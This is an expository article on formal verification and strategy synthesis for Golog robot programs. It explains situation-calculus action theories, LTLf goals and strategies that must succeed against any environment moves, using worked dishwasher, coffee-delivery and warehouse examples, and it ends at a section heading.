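# Synthesising and verifying high-level robot programs against an adversarial environment

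## What is a high-level robot program, and what does it mean to verify one?

A high-level robot program is a set of instructions written in whole actions, such as driving to a room or picking up a dish, while lower layers of software control the wheels and the gripper. The programmer can leave some decisions open, such as which room to visit first, which dish to pick up, or how many rounds to make. Verifying such a program means proving that every run it permits achieves a stated goal, however the open decisions are made. Strategy synthesis automatically constructs a rule, called a strategy, for making the robot's own decisions so that it achieves the goal whatever the environment does. The environment is everything outside the robot's control, including people, other machines and the uncertain outcomes of actions. Both tasks end in a proof that covers every case in a mathematical model of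 the robot and its surroundings.

The subject joins two lines of research. One began in artificial intelligence, where McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the basic form of the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about what actions change. Raymond Reiter later found a compact way to write down the effects of actions, and Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997), in *Golog*, built a programming language on the situation calculus. Its name stands for "Algol in logic", after the early programming language Algol (Lespérance 2024, *Golog & ConGolog*). Reiter set out the whole theory in *Knowledge in Action* (2001). The other line, reactive synthesis, began with Alonzo Church, who asked how to construct a system automatically from a logical specification of its behaviour. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On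 the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, studied this question for specifications in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time. Two earlier attempts had asked only whether some behaviour could satisfy the specification. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) point out in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that these attempts overlooked the need to treat the environment as an adversary.

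*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) combined the two lines of research. One of its two test cases, a dishwasher robot, is small enough to write out in full.

### Describing the robot's world

The robot works in a building with a kitchen and several rooms. It drives between them, carries any number of dirty dishes, and unloads them into the dishwasher in the kitchen. People use dishes and leave them in the rooms at times the robot cannot control or predict. The version Hofmann and Claßen publish has two dishes, d₁ and d₂, and two rooms, r₁ and r₂.

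In the situation calculus, every change in the world results from a named action. A situation is the sequence of actions performed since the initial situation, in which nothing has happened yet. McCarthy and Hayes had used the word to mean the complete state of the universe at an instant. *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000) adopts the definition of a situation as a history, and Golog research has kept to it. Two different histories are therefore different situations, even if they leave every dish in the same place.

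A fluent is a property or relation whose truth can change from one situation to the next. Four fluents matter in the dishwasher example, and four kinds of action change them. At(x) means that the robot is at place x, OnRobot(x) means that dish x is on the robot, DirtyDish(x, y) means that dish x is dirty in room y, and New(x) means that nobody has used dish x yet.

| Action | Who performs it | When it is possible | What it changes |
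|---|---|---|---|
| goto(x) | the robot | x is a room or the kitchen | the robot is at x and nowhere else |
| load(x, y) | the robot | x lies dirty in y and the robot is at y | x is on the robot and no longer in y |
| unload(x) | the robot | x is on the robot and the robot is in the kitchen | x is no longer on the robot |
| addDish(x, y) | other people | x is new and y is a room | x lies dirty in y and is no longer new |

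The third column lists the preconditions. In the formal theory, each becomes an axiom about a predicate called Poss, short for "possible". For unloading, the axiom is Poss(unload(x)) ≡ OnRobot(x) ∧ At(kitchen), where ≡ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and".

Formalising the last column takes more than an axiom for each effect, such as that dish x is on the robot after load(x, y). A proof about the robot also needs axioms for what stays the same. For example, loading d₁ does not move d₂, and driving to the kitchen does not make a dish fall off. These are called frame axioms, and De Giacomo and colleagues estimate that A actions and F fluents require around 2 × A × F of them. Four actions and four fluents would require about 32, most of them obvious. The frame problem is to find a way to do without these axioms.

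Reiter's solution is to take one fluent at a time, collect every way in which an action can make it true or false, and assume that the collection is complete. The result is a single successor state axiom for each fluent. For OnRobot it reads:

> □[a] OnRobot(x) ≡ (∃y. a = load(x, y)) ∨ (OnRobot(x) ∧ a ≠ unload(x))

The box □ means that the statement holds now and after any sequence of actions, [a] means "after action a", ∃y means "for some y", and ∨ means "or". The axiom therefore means that, after any action, dish x is on the robot exactly when the action loaded x from some room, or x was already on the robot and the action did not unload it. Neither goto nor addDish appears in the axiom, so they cannot affect which dishes the robot carries. Four axioms of this form replace the 32.

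Keeping the theory this compact requires assuming that it is complete, meaning that it describes every way the world can change. A real dish can slide off a tray, but the theory has no action with that effect, so any proof about the robot omits that possibility.

The axioms let us work out mechanically what holds after a given history. Suppose the robot starts empty in the kitchen and d₁ is new.

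| After the action | Robot is at | New(d₁) | DirtyDish(d₁, r₁) | OnRobot(d₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial situation) | kitchen | true | false | false |
| addDish(d₁, r₁) | kitchen | false | true | false |
| goto(r₁) | r₁ | false | true | false |
| load(d₁, r₁) | r₁ | false | false | true |
| goto(kitchen) | kitchen | false | false | true |
| unload(d₁) | kitchen | false | false | false |

That starting point was an assumption, because the axioms for the initial situation place the robot in the kitchen but leave open whether a given dish is new, lies dirty in a room, or is on the robot from an earlier round. Even with one room and one dish, the world can begin in three ways. The axioms on the initial situation, the preconditions and the successor state axioms together make up an action theory, and a possible world is any complete assignment of truth values, for every fluent after every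 history, that agrees with the theory. A claim follows from the theory only if it holds in all such worlds. In ordinary programming the initial values of the variables are known, but a Golog programmer can work without that knowledge. De Giacomo and colleagues name this as one of the two main differences between their language and earlier formal models of concurrent programs. The other is that the elementary instructions are actions that affect the world, and the programmer defines these actions by axioms.

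### Reading the program

The action theory defines what the robot can do, and the Golog program specifies what it should do, using a few constructs to combine actions.

| Notation | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| φ? | test | go on only if φ holds now |
| δ₁ ; δ₂ | sequence | perform δ₁, then δ₂ |
| δ₁ \| δ₂ | choice | perform one of the two |
| πx:{…}. δ(x) | pick | choose an object x from the set and perform δ for it |
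| δ* | iteration | perform δ any number of times, possibly none |
| δ₁ ∥ δ₂ | concurrency | perform both, interleaving their actions in any order |

Other familiar constructs are abbreviations. A loop "while φ do δ" stands for (φ?; δ)*; ¬φ?, that is, repeat δ as long as φ holds and leave only once it fails. A pick from a finite set is a choice with one branch for each object. Hofmann and Claßen write "loop δ" for δ*. Their program for the dishwasher robot, with line numbers added, is this:

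```
1  loop
2     while ∃x. OnRobot(x) do  πx:{d₁, d₂}. unload(x) ;
3     πy:{r₁, r₂}. goto(y) ;
4     while ∃x. DirtyDish(x, y) do  πx:{d₁, d₂}. load(x, y) ;
5     goto(kitchen)
6  ∥
7  loop  πx:{d₁, d₂}, y:{r₁, r₂}. addDish(x, y)
```

Line 1 starts a loop that the robot may run any number of times, including zero. In line 2, while there is a dish on the robot, the robot picks one and unloads it. Every action in the program includes its precondition as a test, so unload(x) is short for "test that x is on the robot and the robot is in the kitchen, then unload x". If only d₁ is on the robot, the robot cannot pick d₂, because the test would fail.

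Line 3 picks a room y and sends the robot there. In line 4, the robot loads dirty dishes from that same room, one at a time and in any order. It can return to the kitchen in line 5, and then either begin another round or stop, only when no dirty dishes remain in y.

The symbol in line 6 interleaves all of this with line 7, in which other people pick a dish and a room and leave the dish there. A dish can therefore appear between any two of the robot's actions. If one appears in r₁ while the robot is still loading there, line 4 keeps the robot in the room. One may also appear just after the robot has left. Line 7 models what people might do, and its actions belong to the environment.

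The program requires the robot to clear a room completely and to pass through the kitchen in every round, so the robot never goes straight from one room to the other. It leaves open the choice of room, the order of the dishes and the number of rounds. De Giacomo and colleagues present this mixture of fixed and open behaviour as the point of the language. Classical planning searches for any sequence of actions that leads to a goal, which tends to require too much computation outside simple settings. An almost deterministic program leaves very little to search for, and the more choices the programmer leaves open, the closer the task comes to planning from scratch.

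### Stating what the robot should achieve

A program describes a way of acting, so checking whether it achieves anything requires a separate statement of the goal. Because dishes keep arriving, the goal has to cover the whole run. If it were only a condition to be reached once, such as having no dirty dishes, a robot that never moves would meet it whenever no dish is dirty at the start. Hofmann and Claßen therefore express the goal in LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces.

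An LTLf formula is true or false at a position in a finite run. A run of n actions has states numbered from 0 to n, where state 0 is the initial state and state i is the state after i actions. The simplest formulas are statements about a single state, such as At(r₁) or ∃x,y. DirtyDish(x, y). The usual connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine formulas, and the temporal operators relate one position to later ones. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the temporal operators as follows.

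| Formula | Name | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | i < n, and φ is true at position i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some position from i to n |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every position from i to n |

The only basic temporal operators are "next" (X) and "until" (U). F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. For example, X At(r₁) requires the robot to be in r₁ after the first action, and ¬At(r₁) U DirtyDish(d₁, r₁) requires it to stay out of r₁ until d₁ is dirty there, which must happen at some point.

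The finite end of the run has effects that are easy to miss. At the last position X φ is false for every φ, even for a φ that is always true, because there is no next state. The combination of "eventually" and "always" changes its meaning too. On infinite runs, where most robotics work uses temporal logic, F G p means that from some moment on p holds for ever. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, recommend it for requirements of stability or convergence. On a finite run F G p is true exactly when there is a position j such that p holds at j, at j + 1, and so on up to n. Any such stretch includes n, so p holds at the last state. Conversely, if p holds at the last state, then j = n is a position of the required kind. Hence on finite runs:

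> F G p is true exactly when p holds at the last state.

On an infinite run, the reverse order, G F p, means that p holds infinitely often, as when a patrol keeps returning to the same room. On a finite run, it also means that p holds in the last state, because there must be a p-state at or after every position, including the last. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting the two operators directly is pointless in LTLf, though nesting them with a condition in between is useful. For instance, G(DirtyDish(d₁, r₁) → F OnRobot(d₁)) means that whenever d₁ lies dirty in r₁, the robot later picks it up.

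The specification for the dishwasher robot is F G ¬∃x,y. DirtyDish(x, y). By the argument just given, this requires only that no dirty dish is in any room when the run ends. A dirty dish may sit in r₂ for most of the run without violating it. The formula also does not mention the dishwasher.

### Running, verifying and synthesising

Given an action theory, a program and a specification, one can do three things, each of which involves "executing the program" in some sense.

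In Golog's original form, an interpreter runs a program by reasoning about the preconditions and effects of actions to find one sequence that the program permits from beginning to end. The robot then carries out that sequence. All open choices are treated as the robot's own, so one successful sequence is enough. Hofmann and Claßen, in *Strategy Synthesis for First-Order Agent Programs over Finite Traces*, a short overview of the same work, use the customary terms "angelic" for the robot's choices and "demonic" for the environment's. If the interpreter may also choose what people do with their dishes, it can satisfy the dishwasher specification by choosing an execution in which nobody leaves any.

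Verifying the program means proving that every complete execution satisfies the specification in every world that agrees with the action theory. This is false for the dishwasher program. In a world where d₁ is new, a run can end after someone performs the single action addDish(d₁, r₁), which leaves a dirty dish in r₁. This run is complete because both loops allow any number of repetitions, including none for the robot, so the program allows the robot to clean up but does not require it to.

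Synthesising a strategy means finding a way to restrict the program so that the claim becomes true. A strategy is a rule that determines which of its available actions the robot may take after each possible history. It may discard any of the robot's options but none of the environment's, so people can still leave every dish they could leave under the unrestricted program. Hofmann and Claßen require every remaining run to satisfy the specification in every world that agrees with the theory. They also require that the robot always returns to a point where it has nothing left to do and the program may end, so that endless activity does not count as success.

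A suitable strategy for the dishwasher robot is to start a round whenever a dirty dish lies in some room and go to that room. The robot rests when it is back in the kitchen and no room has a dirty dish. This strategy rules out the run in which someone leaves d₁ in r₁ and nothing more happens, because it sends the robot to r₁ at that point. Nobody can leave the same dish twice, so the robot catches up after at most two interruptions.

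Verification is the special case of synthesis in which the environment controls every action in the program. The strategy then has nothing to decide, and the only question is whether all runs satisfy the specification. A failed verification shows that some run violates the specification, but the robot might have avoided that run by choosing differently, whereas a failed synthesis shows, if the method is complete, that no way of resolving the robot's choices would guarantee the specification.

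A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the modelled environment does. This is a stronger condition than satisfiability, which requires only that some run makes the formula true. Early work on synthesis had trouble with this distinction. For example, G ¬∃x,y. DirtyDish(x, y) requires that no room ever contain a dirty dish. The formula is satisfiable, since people may happen to leave no dirty dishes. But it is not realizable, because the robot cannot stop anyone from putting one down, and by the time it reacts the formula is already false.

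### Why passing tests does not prove a claim about all runs

One could also test the robot, in simulation or in a real building, by checking whether the rooms are clean at the end. Each test covers one run in one world, so a pass shows only that the strategy worked in that run. A single failure is enough to refute the claim that the strategy works in every run.

Passing a series of tests can be misleading even in an example this small. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a fixed tour: go to r₁ and clear it, return to the kitchen and unload, go to r₂ and clear it, return and stop. To test it, the engineer starts with two new dishes and an empty robot, distributes the dishes and switches the robot on. Each dish can be in r₁, in r₂ or still in the cupboard, which makes nine arrangements. The tour passes all nine tests but fails the specification, because someone can leave d₂ in r₁ while the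 robot is busy in r₂, and the robot will not go back. The tests covered every arrangement of the dishes, but only the case where they arrive before the robot starts.

A more careful engineer would also vary the timing. For the fixed tour, tests could in principle cover every case, since the robot takes a limited number of steps and people have only two dishes to leave. Tests can't cover every case for the program itself, because nothing in lines 1 to 5 prevents the robot from driving to an empty room and back any number of times before it stops. Each number of trips gives a different run, so there are infinitely many runs, and any finite set of tests leaves out almost all of them. Random testing also mostly samples likely runs, while the claim covers every possible run, including those where a visitor's timing is as bad as it could be.

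Exhaustive checking can cover infinitely many runs because it examines states, whereas testing examines individual runs. When the robot returns to the kitchen after visiting an empty room, the dishes are where they were and the same part of the program remains to be executed. The thousandth such trip is no different from the first as far as the specification is concerned, so this state only has to be checked once. For a restricted but still expressive class of action theories and programs, Hofmann and Claßen prove that a finite graph of such states is enough: every run satisfies the specification exactly when the specification is fulfilled in every reachable state where the program may stop.

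## How are the environment's moves written into the model?

A graph of states can support a proof of what the robot can guarantee only if it marks which steps are the robot's and which are the environment's. The original semantics of Golog does not make this distinction. It uses a relation Do(δ, s, s′), which holds when the program δ, started in situation s, can end in situation s′. This relation leaves every open choice to the robot, so a proof that such an s′ exists gives the robot a sequence of actions to carry out.

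This breaks down when someone or something else decides part of what happens. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2021), in *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, use the example of a robot that starts at position 0 on a track. The action fwd moves it forward by one or two positions, and the robot cannot control which. The action bk1 moves it back by exactly one. Suppose it has to reach position 2. Do holds, because a single fwd may cover two positions, but fwd alone is useless as an instruction, because it may cover only one. No other fixed sequence guarantees reaching position 2 either. A sequence of f forward and b backward moves, if the robot can complete it, may end anywhere from f − b to 2f − b. This range is a single position only when f = 0, and then the robot never leaves its starting point. A rule based on the robot's current position does work: go forward when short of 2, go back when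 beyond it, and stop on it. Lespérance (2024), in lecture slides with the same title, points out that in such a domain Do only means that the program can succeed if the robot and the environment cooperate.

### Environment reactions

De Giacomo and Lespérance fix this by giving every action an extra argument, e, for the environment's reaction. The robot performs the agent action fwd, the environment supplies e, and together they form the system action fwd(e). On the track, e is either "one position" or "two positions". Each system action has exactly one result, so Reiter's successor state axioms still work.

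Each action now has two preconditions. PossAg(A(x), s) states when the robot may perform A(x), and Poss(A(x, e), s) states when the full action with reaction e can occur. An action theory of this kind must satisfy two requirements, in which ⊃ means "if … then":

> Reaction independence: for every e, Poss(A(x, e), s) ⊃ PossAg(A(x), s)
>
> Reaction existence: PossAg(A(x), s) ⊃ ∃e. Poss(A(x, e), s)

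Under the first, no reaction can make an action possible that was not already permitted, so the robot can tell whether it may act before it knows the reaction. Under the second, every permitted action has at least one reaction, so the environment cannot prevent the robot from performing the action, though it can spoil the outcome.

Older methods achieve a similar effect. One represents a coin toss as two separate actions, flipHead and flipTail, and then has to specify that the person tossing the coin can't choose between them. In another, the action flip only enables two outside events, head and tail, one of which then occurs. De Giacomo and Lespérance consider both methods cumbersome because of the bookkeeping they need.

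### What it means to force success

With the reaction as a separate argument, a formula can treat the two sides differently: some action of the robot, but every reaction of the environment. De Giacomo and Lespérance use this to define AgtCanForce(δ, s), which holds when the robot can bring δ to a successful end from s whatever the reactions are. The robot can do so in either of two cases:

- the program may end now, so the robot can stop; or
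- the program permits some action now after which, for every possible reaction, the robot can still force success with what remains of the program.

The second case uses the notion it defines. To make this a proper definition, De Giacomo and Lespérance take the smallest collection that obeys both rules, known as the least fixpoint:

AgtCanForce is the least set W of pairs (δ, s) that contains (δ, s) whenever either δ may end in s, or δ permits an action a in s such that every possible reaction e leads to some pair (δ′, do(a(e), s)) in W.

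Here δ′ is what remains of the program, and do(a(e), s) is the situation after a(e). De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that if every action has only one possible reaction, AgtCanForce holds exactly when the program has some successful run. Classical Golog is therefore the special case in which the environment has no choice of reaction.

The word "least" does a lot of work, as a coffee-delivery robot shows. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, describe a robot that has to bring coffee from a kitchen to several offices behind locked doors. It can press a button to ask for a door to open, but the environment chooses which door. The robot's other actions (picking up a cup, putting it down and moving) have a single reaction, Success. Let Waiting(r) mean that the door of office r is open and r has had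 no coffee. The program is then:

```
1  loop
2     Pickup ;
3     while ¬∃r. Waiting(r) do  PressButton ;
4     πr. Waiting(r)? ; MoveTo(r) ; PutDown ; MoveTo(kitchen)
5  ; ∀r. Delivered(r)?
```

Line 3 follows the paper's description in words rather than its printed formula. The formula tests for a waiting office directly after the button press, so the program would get stuck whenever the door opened at an office that already has its coffee. Success means completing the program, which line 5 allows only when every office has its coffee. There is no separate temporal specification.

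A counter limits how often each door can open. In this example, there are two offices, A and B, and each door can open at most twice. The rows of the table run backwards from success. In every row, the robot is in the kitchen holding a cup.

| | State of the offices | Robot's action | Possible reactions | Why the robot can force success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A served; B open and unserved | deliver to B | Success | the program may then end |
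| 2 | A served; B closed; A's door cannot open again | press | B opens | row 1 |
| 3 | A served; B closed; A's door can open once more | press | A opens, or B opens | row 2, or row 1 |
| 4 | both unserved and closed | press | A opens, or B opens | deliver there and fetch another cup; then row 3, with the names exchanged if B came first |

Each row depends only on rows above it, so all four belong to the least set. The robot needs at most three presses. With n offices and k openings per door, the last office opens by press (n − 1)k + 1.

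Without the counter, the environment can open A's door again and again in row 3, each time putting the robot back where it was. Any justification for including row 3 would therefore depend on row 3 itself. The least set contains only pairs whose justification ends, so it excludes row 3, and the robot cannot force success. The largest set in which every member satisfies one of the two rules would include row 3, and so would count a robot that presses a button for ever as successful.

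A robot can also fail by getting stuck. In an example from Lespérance's slides, a tyre may go flat on any drive, and the car can change it only at a place with a spare. One of the places next to the start has no spare. If the tyre goes flat on the way there, the car can neither change it nor drive on, so a strategy that guarantees reaching the destination cannot go there first.

### Environment actions

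In the dishwasher example, dishes turn up regardless of what the robot has just done, so it is unclear which action their arrival should be a reaction to. Hofmann and Claßen keep actions as they are in the ordinary situation calculus and divide those in the program into the robot's and the environment's, which makes addDish a separate environment action. The robot and the environment don't take turns. At each point, the strategy offers a set of actions, and the environment picks the one that happens next.

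Formally, a strategy is a function of the world, the history so far and what remains of the program. Hofmann and Claßen impose five conditions:

1. The strategy is defined at the start, in every world that agrees with the action theory.
2. It offers only actions that the program can perform next.
3. It is defined at every point to which an action it offers can lead.
4. It includes every environment action that the program permits at that point.
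5. It offers nothing at all only where the program may end.

The fourth condition stops the robot from blocking the environment. Suppose d₁ lies dirty in r₁, the robot has arrived there, and nobody has used d₂. The strategy may include load(d₁, r₁), but it must include addDish(d₂, r₁) and addDish(d₂, r₂). The environment can do either of these before the robot loads d₁, and with ten unused dishes it could put down all ten before the robot loaded one. Hofmann and Claßen compare this to supervisory control, a branch of control theory in which a supervisor can disable some of a system's events but not others.

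The strategy takes the world as an input, so the robot may act differently depending on whether d₁ started on its tray or in r₁. The definition therefore assumes that the robot can tell such worlds apart. A single strategy that works without this knowledge is harder to find, as De Giacomo and Lespérance note about their own framework.

The models also differ in how a run ends. In De Giacomo and Lespérance's model, the robot ends the run by choosing a special action, stop. In Hofmann and Claßen's model, the robot can only rest, which means offering no action of its own at a point where the program may end. The environment then either ends the run or continues it. Hofmann and Claßen call a strategy terminating if every infinite run keeps returning to such resting points. A run can still go on forever if the environment keeps acting, so they rule this out by assuming that the environment eventually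 stops.

This assumption excludes nothing in the dishwasher example, since people have two dishes and can leave each of them only once. It matters when an environment action can recur without limit. Suppose visitors could also switch a lamp on and off. They might do this for ever while the robot rests, which the assumption rules out. But they might also do it while a dirty dish lies in r₁ and the robot is waiting for its load action to be chosen. Taken literally, the definition of a terminating strategy covers this run too, and since the run never reaches a resting point, no strategy would qualify. This would happen even though the lamp has no bearing on the dishes and the visitors would, by assumption, eventually stop. A modeller can avoid the problem by limiting how often the environment may act, as the fluent New does for dishes and the counter does for doors.

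### The disagreement between the two groups

Hofmann and Claßen argue that turn-taking models cannot capture an environment that performs any number of actions before the robot can respond. In the usual form of LTLf synthesis, which *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) sets out, the agent first sets its own variables at each step, the environment then sets the others, and the agent decides when to stop. The nondeterministic situation calculus also alternates between the agent's action and the environment's reaction.

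That claim is too strong if a reaction can combine several events. After each robot action, a single reaction could specify, for each unused dish, whether it stays unused, appears in r₁ or appears in r₂. With two unused dishes, there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible reactions. In general, D dishes and R rooms require (R + 1)^D reactions, while Hofmann and Claßen need only R × D environment actions. With three dishes and three rooms, that is 64 reactions compared with 9 environment actions. Combining events also omits the states between arrivals, so a temporal formula that refers to the next state may change its truth value.

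The difference over who ends the run is harder to remove by changing the encoding. If neither of the two dishes in a building has been used yet, and the only requirement is that no room contains a dirty dish at the end, a robot that may end the run itself can succeed by stopping at once. Hofmann and Claßen's robot has to be ready for both dishes to be used, because the run may continue while it is idle. Their model seems to describe a robot on duty all day better.

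De Giacomo and colleagues object that Hofmann and Claßen's program constrains the environment as well as the robot. In the dishwasher program, dishes appear only because of line 7. Without that line, the action theory would still describe addDish and allow it for every new dish, but no run would contain it, so a proof would cover only visitors who never leave dishes. In Hofmann and Claßen's second test case, a warehouse robot moves boxes between shelves and may drop one, breaking the fragile objects inside. The program allows the drop only after the robot takes a box and before it moves away with it. After that, the robot is still holding the box and the precondition for dropping it is still met, but the program no longer allows the drop.

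De Giacomo and colleagues include only the robot's actions in its program and specify the environment's reactions in the action theory. The theory lists the possible reactions to each action, which are the same wherever the action occurs in the program. A second program can then restrict these reactions. Similarly, the earlier paper *A Model of Contingent Planning for Agent Programming Languages* (Lespérance, De Giacomo and Ozgovde, 2008) uses programs to represent both the agent's task and the behaviour of other agents.

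In the dishwasher example this is mostly a matter of notation. On Hofmann and Claßen's conference poster, one label marks lines 1 to 5 as the agent's and another marks line 7 as the environment's, so the program is already two programs side by side. The objection is stronger in the warehouse example, because the robot's and the environment's steps are in one sequence. A programmer who rearranges the robot's part could remove one of the environment's options without noticing, and the proof would then cover fewer cases.

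The choice of model also affects which problems people solve. *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) adapts both test cases to environment reactions. The warehouse carried over easily, since a box that breaks when the robot drops it is a natural reaction. The dishwasher robot changed more. All its dishes, some clean and some dirty, are in place from the start, and no new ones arrive. Only unloading can go wrong, and it fails for a dirty dish until the robot has washed it. Results for the two versions of the dishwasher robot therefore concern different problems.

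### What "adversarial" covers

De Giacomo and colleagues call the environment adversarial, and Hofmann and Claßen treat it as one of two players in a game, but neither model gives the environment a goal. In both, the proof covers every sequence of moves the model permits, including the least convenient ones, such as a door system that reopens A's office until its counter runs out. Neither model considers likelihood, so a reaction that might occur once in a million presses counts as much as the usual one. De Giacomo and Lespérance mention earlier work by Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque that also gave actions an extra argument chosen by nature, but that work assigned a probability to each value.

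The proof does not cover events missing from the model, such as the dish sliding off the tray. In the coffee robot's model, MoveTo, Pickup and PutDown have only the reaction Success, so no door closes in front of the robot and it never drops a cup. Even a helpful act can fall outside the guarantee. In the dishwasher example, no action in the theory corresponds to a visitor taking d₁ back to the kitchen. If this happens, d₁ is still in r₁ in the model, and the robot's next step is to go there and load it.

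## How does an infinite set of situations become a finite game?

An algorithm that proves what a strategy guarantees has to cover every situation that can arise. Even the dishwasher robot can face infinitely many situations, because each extra trip to an empty room adds more.

Objects can also make the set of situations infinite. In Hofmann and Claßen's warehouse example, a box may contain any number of objects, and the programmer knows neither how many nor which of them are fragile. The theory leaves the contents open, so infinitely many worlds are consistent with it, and the strategy has to succeed in all of them. A model with clocks also has infinitely many possible clock readings. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, Hofmann (2023) considers a robot that must switch on its camera some time before it grasps anything. He proves that synthesis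 is still possible with such timing constraints, but reports that the method does not scale well.

Obtaining a finite game requires treating infinitely many situations as the same without changing the answer. Hofmann and Claßen do this for histories, objects and worlds at once, but only for a restricted class of theories and programs.

### Why restrictions are necessary

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. In general, it is undecidable whether a Golog program has a strategy that satisfies a given specification. Hofmann and Claßen make it decidable by imposing three restrictions together:

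1. All formulas belong to C², the two-variable fragment of first-order logic with counting.
2. The successor state axioms are acyclic, which limits how the changes in one fluent may depend on other fluents.
3. All actions in the program are ground, meaning that they contain names of particular objects and no variables.

Lifting any one of these while keeping the other two makes the problem undecidable again.

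A C² formula uses at most two variables, though it may reuse them, and its fluents have at most two arguments. It can express counts, such as "dish x is dirty in at most one room". Grädel, Otto and Rosen proved in 1997 that an algorithm can decide whether such a formula is satisfiable, that is, true in some world. No algorithm can do this for first-order logic as a whole. A program can get past the test φ? in some world exactly when φ is satisfiable, so a method that verified programs with arbitrary first-order tests would also decide satisfiability for all of first-order logic, which is impossible. C² cannot express some everyday facts, such as "whatever is inside something that is inside a box is inside the box", because they relate three objects.

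The dishwasher program satisfies the restriction to ground actions, because a pick from {d₁, d₂} is shorthand for a choice between two ground actions. A pick from all objects is far more powerful. *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of GOLOG Programs* (Zarrieß and Claßen, 2014) sketches how a program with such picks can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols, one cell at a time, on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts.

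In the sketch, objects serve as tape cells. NextTo(x, y) means that cell y is next to cell x, and Visited(x) means that the head has been on x. When the head is on the last cell, x, and has to move right, the program picks an unused object as the next cell:

> πy. ¬Visited(y)? ; extend(x, y)

Here extend(x, y), one way to fill in the details, places y next to x, marks y as visited and moves the head to y. It changes only facts about x and y, and the test needs few variables, so the program obeys the other two restrictions. The machine halts exactly when some run reaches a situation where a fluent Halted is true, so an algorithm that could verify G ¬Halted for every such program would solve the halting problem. Verification is a special case of synthesis, so synthesis is undecidable for these programs too. If the pick were limited to {d₁, d₂}, the tape would have only two cells and the construction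 would fail.

Acyclicity concerns effect descriptors, the parts of axioms that determine which objects an action affects. In the warehouse, drop(b) breaks every object x for which In(x, b) ∧ Fragile(x) holds, provided that b contains no bubble wrap. The formula is the effect descriptor, and the proviso is a context condition, which determines only whether the effect takes place. A theory's dependency graph has an arrow from a fluent F to a fluent G whenever G occurs in an effect descriptor for F, and the theory is acyclic if the arrows form no cycle. The warehouse theory has arrows from Broken to In and Fragile, from At to Holding and In (moving a box also moves its contents), and from In to Wrap. These form no cycle. The dishwasher's effect descriptors contain no fluents, so its theory has no arrows.

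Zarrieß and Claßen (2016), in *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, show what a cycle can do. They imitate a machine that stores two whole numbers and can only add one, subtract one, test for zero, jump between instructions and halt. Such machines can compute whatever a Turing machine can. The theory describes an infinite chain of objects that starts at 0, where Adj(x, y) means that y comes directly after x. A fluent C marks the object whose place in the chain is the counter's current value. After the action inc, which has no arguments,

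> C(x) holds exactly when ∃y. C(y) ∧ Adj(y, x) held before.

The program is ground and all formulas are in C², but the effect descriptor for C contains C itself. A fixed, finite list of actions can therefore raise the counter without limit.

Unlike earlier decidable classes, the acyclic class allows an action to affect any number of objects that are not among its arguments. For example, moving a briefcase moves everything in it. Zarrieß and Claßen also prove decidability for "flat" theories, in which effect descriptors may form cycles but may not contain quantifiers, so the three restrictions are only one of the combinations that make the problem decidable. The counter's axiom is neither acyclic nor flat.

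### What remains of the program

The program is the easiest part to make finite. A program graph has a node for each program that may remain to be executed. Each edge carries an action and a guard, the condition under which the program allows that action. Each node also has a termination condition, which holds when the program may end there.

Simple rules produce the guards and termination conditions from the structure of the program. For example, δ₁; δ₂ may end when both parts may end. An action from δ₂ can come first only if δ₁ may end without doing anything, so the termination condition of δ₁ becomes part of that action's guard. This is how the loop "while there is a dish on the robot, unload" turns into the guard "no dish is on the robot" for the action that follows it. With just one room, r, and one dish, d, and after merging nodes that differ only in leftover empty programs, the dishwasher's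 graph has three nodes:

| Node | What remains | Robot's edges | May the program end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the whole program | unload(d) if d is on the robot, to Unload; goto(r) if nothing is on the robot, to Room | yes |
| Unload | finish unloading, then visit the room | the same as at Start | no |
| Room | clear the room, then return | load(d, r) if d is dirty in r, to Room; goto(kitchen) if no dish is dirty in r, to Start | no |

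Every node also has an edge back to itself for the environment's action addDish(d, r), with the guard New(d). Start and Unload have the same edges but different termination conditions. A robot that has just returned with a dish may stop without unloading it, but once it unloads the dish, it must visit the room again before it may stop.

Hofmann and Claßen also require the sequence of actions so far to determine what remains of the program. The program (a; b) | (a; c) violates this because, after a, the rest could be b or c. In their work on propositional theories, De Giacomo and colleagues require only that at most one of the remaining programs can continue or end. Their condition accepts (a; e?; b) | (a; ¬e?; c), where the fluent e determines which branch can continue.

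Interleaving can make the graph large, because each node has to record how far every parallel part has got. Zarrieß and Claßen (2014) show that the number of nodes is at most exponential in the program's length. For first-order programs without interleaving, De Giacomo and colleagues obtain a graph that grows only linearly with the program. They keep picked objects as variables in the graph and choose their values only when they combine the graph with a model of the domain. As a result, only the game grows with the number of objects.

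### Turning questions about the future into questions about the start

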